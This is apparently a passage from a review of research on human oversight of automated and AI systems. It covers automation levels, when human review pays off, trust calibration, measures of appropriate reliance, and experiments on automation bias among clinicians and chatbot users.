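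Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation was software that guided operators through procedures, but the failure was in a plant valve. The software kept working, and more help from it might well make a faulty valve easier to deal with. They also objected that the study had few crews and did not measure routine performance. They said its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, when it should have tested whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

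The objection about the valve is strong because the effect concerns failures of the automation itself. But it only removes a piece of contrary evidence, without showing that the effect occurs among experienced professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

A newer experiment, also with students, supports part of the effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close and what to do. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude itself. The software missed six of the 30 conflicts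 in both groups, and students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster.

This result fits the idea that people recover faster when they have been making the decisions themselves. The experiment does not show which group would be safer overall in real air traffic control, where software that missed one conflict in five would be unacceptable.

### Automation and control as separate dimensions

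Most of the scales assume that as the machine does more, the person controls less. Ben Shneiderman instead treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control when it inflates, while a bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with hardly any automation. A digital camera combines automation with control, since it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture, previews it and can change the settings.

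*Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shneiderman wants to avoid two dangers. One is the "irony of automation", in which a machine does the routine work and leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. The other is too much human control, which can let a person make a disastrous mistake the machine could have blocked.

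The refund software could follow the same approach. It might pay ordinary claims without prior approval, while the manager sets a maximum amount, sees the reason for every payment and can cancel any payment within a week. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is level 7, higher than a system that waits for a clerk to approve each payment. Yet the manager may have more control over the shop's money than a clerk who clicks "approve" 400 times a day.

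The evidence on automation failures limits this argument. A maximum set in advance works even if nobody is paying attention later, but someone has to notice a bad payment to cancel it, and people who no longer make the decisions may be worse at noticing. In slides for NASA, Wickens suggests that transparency (displays that show what the automation is doing) can reduce this problem by supporting situation awareness. High automation and high control can therefore coexist, but the case for this is strongest when control consists of limits that the system itself enforces.

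Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a different objection in 2002, which applies to scales in general. They argued that designers cannot hand a task from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged, because automation changes what people do. For example, a clerk who used to investigate claims and now approves payments has a new job, which depends on what the software shows.

For example, two refund systems could both be at level 5, but one shows the clerk the customer's photograph of the damage beside the delivery record, while the other shows only a name and an amount. The clerk has the same authority in both, but can catch a wrong payment far more easily with the first. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* likewise argues that how well a person and an AI perform together depends on how well their roles fit.

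Merat and Louw make a similar point about cars at SAE Levels 2 to 4, where control can pass back and forth between driver and vehicle. They argue that designers need to know more about how drivers stay attentive during long periods of automation, which the SAE level does not describe.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider complex systems essentially unpredictable and doubt that designers can predict people's performance from earlier experiments. They prefer to study such systems directly and draw design principles from what they find. This is good advice for a nuclear plant, but a deployer still has to choose an initial design before there is anything to study. A scale of automation levels is useful for listing the choices, provided the deployer then tests the chosen design with its own staff.

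### Criteria for choosing a level

Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* treats the effects on human performance as the primary criteria for choosing what to automate. A deployer also needs to consider the task, especially five of its properties.

The first two factors are severity, or how much harm a wrong action could do, and reversibility, or whether anyone can undo it. A serious but reversible mistake may be less of a problem than a moderate, irreversible one.

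The right level also depends on the time available, because approval works only if the person has time to understand what they are approving. In Tempe, the alert came too late for any driver to respond. When a task moves this fast, the machine must be able to act safely by itself, or the deployer must slow the task down.

Some tasks are much easier to check than others. A clerk can compare a refund with the original price in seconds, but checking a summary of a 60-page medical record may mean reading the record, which uses up most of the time the summary saved.

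Finally, the deployer needs to know how reliable the system is in that setting. A developer's general test scores are a weak guide, because a model may not suit local conditions, as happened at the clinics in Nairobi.

These criteria lead to different choices in different settings. When AI drafts ordinary text, such as an invitation to an office party, mistakes are usually minor, and the writer already knows the facts and has time to correct the draft. The AI can therefore write the whole draft, as long as a person sends it. The same software needs stricter limits when it drafts a hospital discharge letter, because a mistake in the list of medicines is more dangerous and harder to spot.

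In medical triage, staff sort patients by how urgently they need care. If software wrongly sends someone with a heart attack to the back of the queue, staff may have only minutes to correct the error before the delay does permanent damage. A nurse can quickly check some of the evidence by looking at the patient and measuring their pulse and blood pressure, but some dangerous conditions show few early signs.

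It therefore makes sense to automate much of the collection and analysis of information while a nurse decides on priority. The hospital could also let the software move a patient up the queue by itself, but never down. This would make the most dangerous error less likely, though if the software moved too many people up, the urgent queue would slow down for everyone. The hospital would have to test for this with its own patients, since a tool that works well for adults in one city may do badly in a children's hospital.

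When an agent makes payments, the severity of a mistake depends on the amount, and its reversibility depends on the payment method. A shop may be able to cancel store credit but not recover a bank transfer. A reviewer can easily check an amount against an invoice but will find it hard to recognise a convincing fake. Most payments don't need to happen within seconds, so a company can add a delay with little disruption.

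Feng and colleagues recommend the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions. They warn that users may lose interest and approve things without thinking, and that an agent may fail to identify which actions are important enough to need approval. The company can put the rules in the payment system instead of relying on the agent's judgement. For example, the agent could pay known suppliers up to a fixed daily total, while the bank blocks anything larger until an employee confirms it. A new supplier's first payment could wait a day. These limits would still work if the agent accepted a fake invoice, although the company could lose up to the daily total.

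None of the five criteria favours human involvement for its own sake. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent with no user involvement may be justified when people would introduce errors the agent would avoid, or when it works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

### When human review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help a deployer decide whether a person should check each action. Let *p* be the probability that the system makes an error, *d* the probability that a reviewer catches it, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *c* the cost of one review. Review pays when

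*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In this invented example, the refund software is wrong in one case in 100 (*p* = 0.01), reviewers catch 60% of the errors (*d* = 0.6), each uncaught error costs £500 and each review costs £2. The expected benefit of a review is 0.01 × 0.6 × £500 = £3, which is more than the £2 it costs.

If the reviewers are tired and catch only 30%, the benefit falls to £1.50, which is less than the £2 cost of review. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 40%, because 0.01 × 0.4 × £500 = £2. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, when students were more fatigued, they resolved fewer of the conflicts that the software had missed. This supports the assumption that fatigue lowers the catch rate, but not the size of the drop assumed here.

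Stopping the reviews would not solve the problem. Without them, the shop would lose £5,000 to ten errors in 1,000 refunds. Tired reviewers would reduce this loss to £3,500 but cost £2,000, for a total of £5,500, so stopping the reviews would save only £500.

The shop would do better to reduce the loss from each error. Suppose it pays refunds as store credit that it can cancel for a week, and finds the errors in its weekly accounts in time to recover four-fifths of the money. Each error then costs £100 instead of £500, and 1,000 refunds lose £1,000 without anyone reviewing them individually. The old arrangement would cost £4,000 in total even with alert reviewers. The £3,000 difference can offset the new arrangement's own costs, such as customers disliking store credit. Alternatively, the shop could limit how much the software can pay without a clerk.

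The shop could also review only the riskiest cases. Suppose it can identify 100 refunds, perhaps those for expensive goods or new customers, that contain five of the ten errors. Alert reviewers would catch three of these, saving £1,500 for £200 of work. That is a net gain of £1,300, compared with £1,000 for reviewing all 1,000 refunds. Reviewing the remaining 900 would save about £1.67 per refund, less than the £2 each review costs.

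If a better model halves the error rate to 0.005, the benefit of review by alert staff falls from £3 to £1.50, so checking every case is no longer worthwhile even though errors still happen. The catch rate may fall too. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on automation, describes a conundrum in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. A deployer should therefore measure the catch rate again after each improvement to the model, for example by adding a few refunds known to be wrong to the reviewers' queue.

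The formula leaves out reviewers' mistakes in rejecting correct refunds, which cost money and annoy customers. It also uses an average loss, which can hide a small chance of a ruinous one. The past error rate may not last, because a fraudster who discovers which claims get through will submit more of them. In triage, *L* would have to include a patient's death. A hospital can still use the calculation to compare ways of spending its staff's time, but it should not let the software decide alone just because the result is below the break-even point.

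## Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A clerk who rejected every refund proposed by a piece of software would catch all its mistakes but make it useless. Human factors researchers first approached the problem by studying people's trust in machines. Later researchers have tried to measure what people do with a machine's advice, and whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

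### Matching trust to what a system can do

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe how people can trust a machine more or less than its abilities justify. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system too much and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

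Lee and See describe three aspects of the match between trust and capability. Suppose a nurse at a minor injuries clinic uses software that checks X-rays for broken wrists.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. If software classifies 80% of medical images correctly, a nurse who thinks it is almost never wrong overtrusts it, and one who thinks it is guessing distrusts it.

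*Resolution* is how precisely a nurse's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a clinic tries three programs that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. A nurse who expects them to be right 78%, 80% and 82% of the time has poor resolution, although her trust in the second program is perfectly calibrated.

*Specificity* is how closely her trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. The software may be good at finding fractures but bad at measuring how far a broken bone has moved. A nurse with high functional specificity trusts it for the first task and not the second. With high temporal specificity, her trust also changes as the software's abilities change. If the clinic buys a new X-ray machine and the software handles its images badly, she becomes more careful the same day. The crew of the Royal Majesty seem to have lacked temporal specificity,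 since they kept relying on a system that had stopped working properly.

People can base their trust on what a system has done so far, how it works, or what its designers built it for. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. Knowing a system's process or purpose can help a user anticipate mistakes. A nurse who knows that the designers built the software for adults has a reason to doubt it when the patient is a child, even if she has never seen it make a mistake.

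### Why average accuracy is not enough

A clinic can improve its staff's calibration by telling them how often the software is right. But that figure is an average, so a nurse can't tell from it whether the software is right about a particular patient.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. It flags 95% of patients who have the disease and clears 90% of those who do not. They point out that a clinician cannot tell from these figures whether a particular flagged patient has pneumonia.

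Overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose a program checks 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. It flags 95 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 patients without pneumonia. It is right about 905 patients, or roughly 90%, but only 51% of its flags are correct, compared with more than 99% of its all-clears. A doctor who assumed every result had a 90% chance of being right would be well calibrated on average, but would overtrust every flag and slightly undertrust every all-clear.

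Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients, which an average for all patients would not show. Toma and Yusupov cite research in which programs trained on X-rays from people of mixed ages failed badly on children's wrists, because growing bones look different.

### What trust questionnaires miss

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system in general. If a user rates their trust at four out of five, researchers cannot tell from that rating whether the system warrants that much trust, or which of its outputs the user would doubt.

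General attitudes can also be a poor guide to who will notice a mistake. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well the automation is working, though they say this needs more research.

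Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared general ratings with ratings of individual cases. They recruited 418 people in the UK and showed each an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how dependable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers then compared these ratings with the model's performance.

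They also gave different groups different introductions to the system. Only one reliably affected calibration. It showed participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. The effect appeared in the ratings of individual cases but not in the general trust questionnaire, so the questionnaire alone would not have detected it.

Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising because they did not know the correct diagnoses. They also had difficulty distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so their three ratings may have reflected much the same impression. The experiment collected opinions rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether a participant with a suspicious mole would have followed the AI's advice.

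### Measuring what people do

To measure reliance directly, researchers usually sort decisions into four groups.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes its definition from Max Schemmer and colleagues, who describe appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The table alone does not quite capture this, because if the nurse has already spotted a fracture when the software reports it, she has "accepted" its advice without relying on it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains that researchers therefore record the person's own decision before showing them the AI's.

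Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios based on the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both:

- *Relative positive AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases where the AI is right and the person's first answer is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- *Relative positive self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases where the person's first answer is right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps their own answer.

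A perfect user would score 1 on both. Someone who always accepts the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

For example, suppose the nurse and the software each judge whether the same 100 wrists are broken. The software gets 80 right. The nurse, working alone, gets 60 of those 80 right, and 10 of the 20 that the software gets wrong. They therefore disagree on 30 wrists, and the software is right on 20 of them and the nurse on 10. After seeing the software's answers, she switches in 18 of the 20 cases where it is right, so her RAIR is 0.9. But she keeps her own answer in only 3 of the 10 cases where she is right, so her RSR is 0.3.

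These ratios can only be calculated for tasks with right answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, if a model drafts a hospital letter with nine true statements and one false one, a doctor who corrects only the false one has neither accepted nor rejected the whole letter. Researchers can handle this case by scoring each statement separately, but that does not work when someone asks a model whether to leave their partner, because there is no agreed answer to score against.

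### When the person adds accuracy

How accurate the nurse and the software are together depends on how often she accepts its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Let *a* be the software's accuracy, *r* the share of its right advice that she accepts and *w* the share of its wrong advice that she accepts. Let *h* be her own accuracy on cases the software gets right, and *k* her accuracy on those it gets wrong. If her decision to reject advice doesn't depend on whether her own answer is right, then

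team accuracy = *a*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*k*

The first part covers cases where the software is right. The nurse gets these right if she accepts its advice, or if she rejects it but her own answer is also right. The second part covers cases where the software is wrong. She gets these right only if she rejects the advice and knows the answer herself.

In the wrist example, *a* = 0.8, *h* = 0.75, *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9. The nurse's accuracy alone is 0.70 and the software's is 0.80. Their combined accuracy depends on how often she accepts wrong advice.

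| Share of wrong advice accepted (*w*) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 |

At *w* = 0.9, she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The software helps her considerably, but the clinic would make fewer mistakes if she always accepted the advice. For every 100 wrists, she gets two wrong by rejecting correct advice, so she has to correct more than two of the software's errors for her involvement to reduce mistakes overall. In this example, that means rejecting more than 20% of the wrong advice.

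She might instead accept 80% of the software's advice because it is right 80% of the time. If she can't tell good advice from bad, the team then scores only 0.78, which is worse than if she always accepted.

More accurate software is harder for its user to improve on. If the software's accuracy rises to 0.95 and nothing else changes, she must reject more than 95% of its wrong advice to do better than the software alone. She could lower this threshold by rejecting less of the good advice.

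The formula may underestimate how well real teams perform. *Do Students Rely on AI?* cites research in which confident people relied more on themselves, particularly when their first answer was right. If the nurse tends to reject advice when she knows better, she overrides fewer correct answers and corrects more wrong ones than the formula assumes.

### Separating two kinds of error

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

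One problem is that the definition judges each choice by its outcome. If the software is very likely to be right about an image, accepting its answer is sensible even when that answer turns out to be wrong. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, whether the person had a strong reason to prefer their own answer or both answers were about equally likely to be right.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the best choice that information allows. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this ideal decision-maker would follow the AI.

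In the wrist example, the nurse who scored 81 out of 100 followed the software in 25 of the 30 disagreements, or 83%. Suppose 20 of those images were clear and the software was right about 18 of them, while 10 were blurred and it was right about only two. An ideal decision-maker would follow the software on the clear images and the nurse's first answer on the blurred ones. They would get 86 answers right and follow the software in 20 of the 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 67%. By this measure, the nurse relies on the software too much.

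Her score is five points below the ideal, and Guo and colleagues' method separates the causes. If she had still followed the software 25 times but chosen those cases as well as possible, she would have followed it on all the clear images and five of the blurred ones. On average, this would give 83 correct answers. She therefore loses three points by following the software too often, which they call *reliance loss*, and two by following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*.

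They divide each loss by the most the pair could gain over the better of the two working alone, which here is six points (86 minus 80). Her reliance loss is then 0.5 and her discrimination loss is 0.33.

The two problems may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone with wrong beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy may only need to be told the correct figure, whereas someone who does not use the information in front of them may need better incentives or a better display. But their method requires much more data than the simple table. The clinic would need the nurse's unaided answers, the correct diagnoses, and enough cases to work out when the nurse is more reliable than the AI and when the AI is more reliable.

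### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

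| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
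| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from such tasks, but the difference in performance between creative tasks and tasks that involved choosing was statistically significant.

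The last two rows fit the idea that a person has to know when to disagree with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. When classifying bird pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

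Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular workplace. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. The findings therefore apply mainly to that arrangement.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a trial of a language model with doctors. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses, without knowing which group each physician was in.

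Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but that figure comes from only three runs on the six cases, and the confidence interval for its advantage over physicians without AI was wide (2 to 30 percentage points). The researchers had also refined their instructions to the model in advance, whereas many physicians had rarely or never used it. The gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it may therefore reflect poor prompting as well as a failure to accept good advice.

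In a later study, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain, consult GPT-4 and then revise their answers if they wished. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. So physicians do change their minds when an AI disagrees with them, but the improvement does not show whether they would have resisted bad advice.

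Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and questioned whether those studies had given people a fair chance. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

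Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (*g* = +0.30), though the result was also consistent with no effect. The role of feedback could also help explain the lack of learning in Ventura and colleagues' experiment, where participants never found out the correct diagnoses.

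However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it.

These newer publications offer little evidence about stronger models, because Berger and colleagues reanalysed experiments from before mid-2023 and the chest pain trial used the 2023 version of GPT-4. The same gaps may not persist with current systems. A stronger model gives better advice, which should raise the accuracy of people who accept most of it, even if they find it harder to do better than the model alone.

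### The argument for removing the person

If an AI alone makes fewer mistakes than a person using it, keeping the person means accepting more mistakes. In the wrist example, a nurse who cannot tell good advice from bad adds 10 errors for every 1,000 patients, and the clinic must also pay for her time. Vaccaro and colleagues say that, on the measures researchers used, using either the person or the AI alone would have been better on average. Where the AI is the better of the two, this is an argument for full automation.

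The comparison is not always fair, because people often do part of the work credited to the AI. In the chest pain trial, physicians watched a video and had to interpret a recording of the patient's heartbeat, while GPT-4 received a written summary that stated the abnormal finding. The researchers doubt that this affected the results much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the finding. But a clinic that removed its doctors would still need someone or something to examine patients and describe the findings.

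A second reply is that average accuracy gives no extra weight to rare but severe errors. It counts a missed stroke the same as a harmless false alarm. Suppose 10 of the wrist software's 200 errors per 1,000 patients would cause permanent damage. A nurse who rejects 10% of its advice corrects 10 errors and makes 20 new ones. If five of the errors she corrects would have caused permanent damage, and her own mistakes are all minor, total errors rise from 200 to 210 but serious injuries fall from 10 to 5.

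Advanced models sometimes make severe errors. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, interpreted a brain scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for bleeding, which requires fundamentally different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. A test on one scan cannot show how often such errors happen.

People make dangerous mistakes too. Before seeing GPT-4's advice, only 12% of the physicians in the chest pain trial chose the correct response, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department. About a quarter would have told the patient to come back in a week. The possibility of severe errors is therefore a reason to weigh errors by the harm they do, but it is a reason to keep a person involved only if that person catches the serious ones.

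*Conditions can also change* after a deployer measures a system's accuracy. Toma and Yusupov cite a review that found most AI systems for reading medical images performed at least somewhat worse on data from outside the setting where they were developed. Updates can also make a system less accurate. When Goh and colleagues gave the chest pain case to a 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department.

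Someone on site might notice such a change, but the Royal Majesty's crew did not notice theirs for a day. Toma and Yusupov suggest adding software that flags patients who differ from those in the training data. A clinic could also regularly check a sample of cases against confirmed diagnoses. Both measures address the problem more directly than asking a nurse to approve every image.

Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a person in each decision. A harmed patient should be able to find out what happened and hold someone responsible. But if the nurse cannot tell when the software is wrong, her approval mainly makes her someone to blame, as happened to the safety driver in Tempe. The clinic that chose the software and the company that made it could be held responsible without her approval.

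The argument for removing people from decisions is weakest when the decision depends on values. Software may be better than a nurse at finding a fracture, but whether an elderly patient should have surgery depends partly on how the patient weighs pain, risk and independence. Researchers can't measure the AI's accuracy on that question because it has no correct answer. The patient needs to take part in the decision however good the software is, and may want help from someone who can discuss what matters to them.

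Toma and Yusupov go further and argue that population statistics can never provide the certainty needed to diagnose an individual, so clinical judgement must fill the gap. But the same objection applies to clinical judgement, since doctors also learn from earlier patients and can't be certain either. Whether a doctor or a model should decide a particular kind of case depends on which does better at it and how much harm their mistakes cause.

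In the wrist example, the clinic could split the cases, letting the software decide on clear images and the nurse on blurred ones. This would give 86 correct answers out of 100, compared with 80 for the software alone, and the nurse would have fewer images to examine. Few researchers have tested this kind of arrangement. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show a benefit. The clinic would need to check first that the nurse does better on blurred images, and check again whenever it changed the software or the X-ray machine.

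## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

Whether a person adds anything to an AI system depends largely on how often they accept its wrong advice. Researchers use several overlapping terms for the ways this happens, and an imaginary example helps to distinguish them. A pharmacist uses a program that reads each patient's record, suggests a dose and warns of dangerous drug combinations. One patient has weak kidneys and needs 10 mg of a drug, but the program suggests the usual 40 mg.

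*Automation bias* produces two kinds of error. The pharmacist makes a *commission error* if she follows the program's wrong advice and dispenses 40 mg although the kidney results are on the same screen. She makes an *omission error* if the program misses a dangerous combination and she hands over both drugs because she saw no warning.

*Complacency* is a lapse in monitoring. For example, a pharmacist might stop checking kidney results after the program advising her has made no mistakes for months. She is complacent even while the program is right, so her lapse may go unnoticed until the program makes a mistake.

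*Anchoring*, or giving too much weight to the first number seen, can affect a pharmacist who does check the program's advice. She reads the kidney results and works out a dose herself, but she starts from the program's 40 mg and only comes down to 25 mg.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in the Wharton School working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the newer term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing one. For example, a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a dose and copies it down without forming a view. They distinguish this from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person gives a tool a limited task and keeps reasoning, as when the pharmacist converts units on a calculator. They regard automation bias as a matter of particular errors, and cognitive surrender as a broader dependence in which people may come to believe that the AI's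 reasoning is their own.

A record of the dispensed dose would not show whether the pharmacist was complacent or anchored. Telling her to look at the kidney results would help only if she were complacent.

### Experiments with radiologists

The usual benchmark for automation bias in medicine is a mammography experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Sánchez reviews it and later research in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

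| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would likely accept from real software.

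In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal when they worked alone and only 23% when they saw the mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Accepting a false mark is a commission error. Sánchez reports that radiologists' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, which can lead to an omission error.

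Experience mattered even more in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. Early-stage trainees chose correctly in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Across all cases, advanced trainees chose correctly 91% of the time when the estimate was right and 89% when it was wrong.

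The early-stage trainees could barely tell which estimates were wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 4 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones. The advanced trainees' medians were 5 and 1.

Wrong advice hardly affected these advanced trainees but badly misled Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, and the reason is unclear. Possibly it was because the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and came with a written description of the findings, so anyone who knew the field could spot them. Experience may protect people mainly from errors it helps them see. The simulation had only ten trainees in each group, and the two radiologists who approved the cases also decided the right answers.

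Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so general knowledge of AI may protect people less than knowledge of radiology does. He treats most of the evidence that reliance on AI harms clinicians' performance as a reason for further research, because it comes from single studies or weakly designed ones.

### Experiments with chatbots

Shaw and Nave studied reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

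In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles and, when they did, followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. People with access were also more confident overall, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

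The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone got most of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

The answers also cannot show whether people had stopped thinking, which is how surrender is defined. A participant who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would have given the same answer as one who copied it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people adopt wrong answers than that they do so without deliberating.

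*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not done. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult a model. The researchers repeated it with prerecorded wrong answers, because the live model had sometimes failed to respond, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In a later experiment, the answer appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

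Across the experiments that measured accuracy, unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Participants with AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

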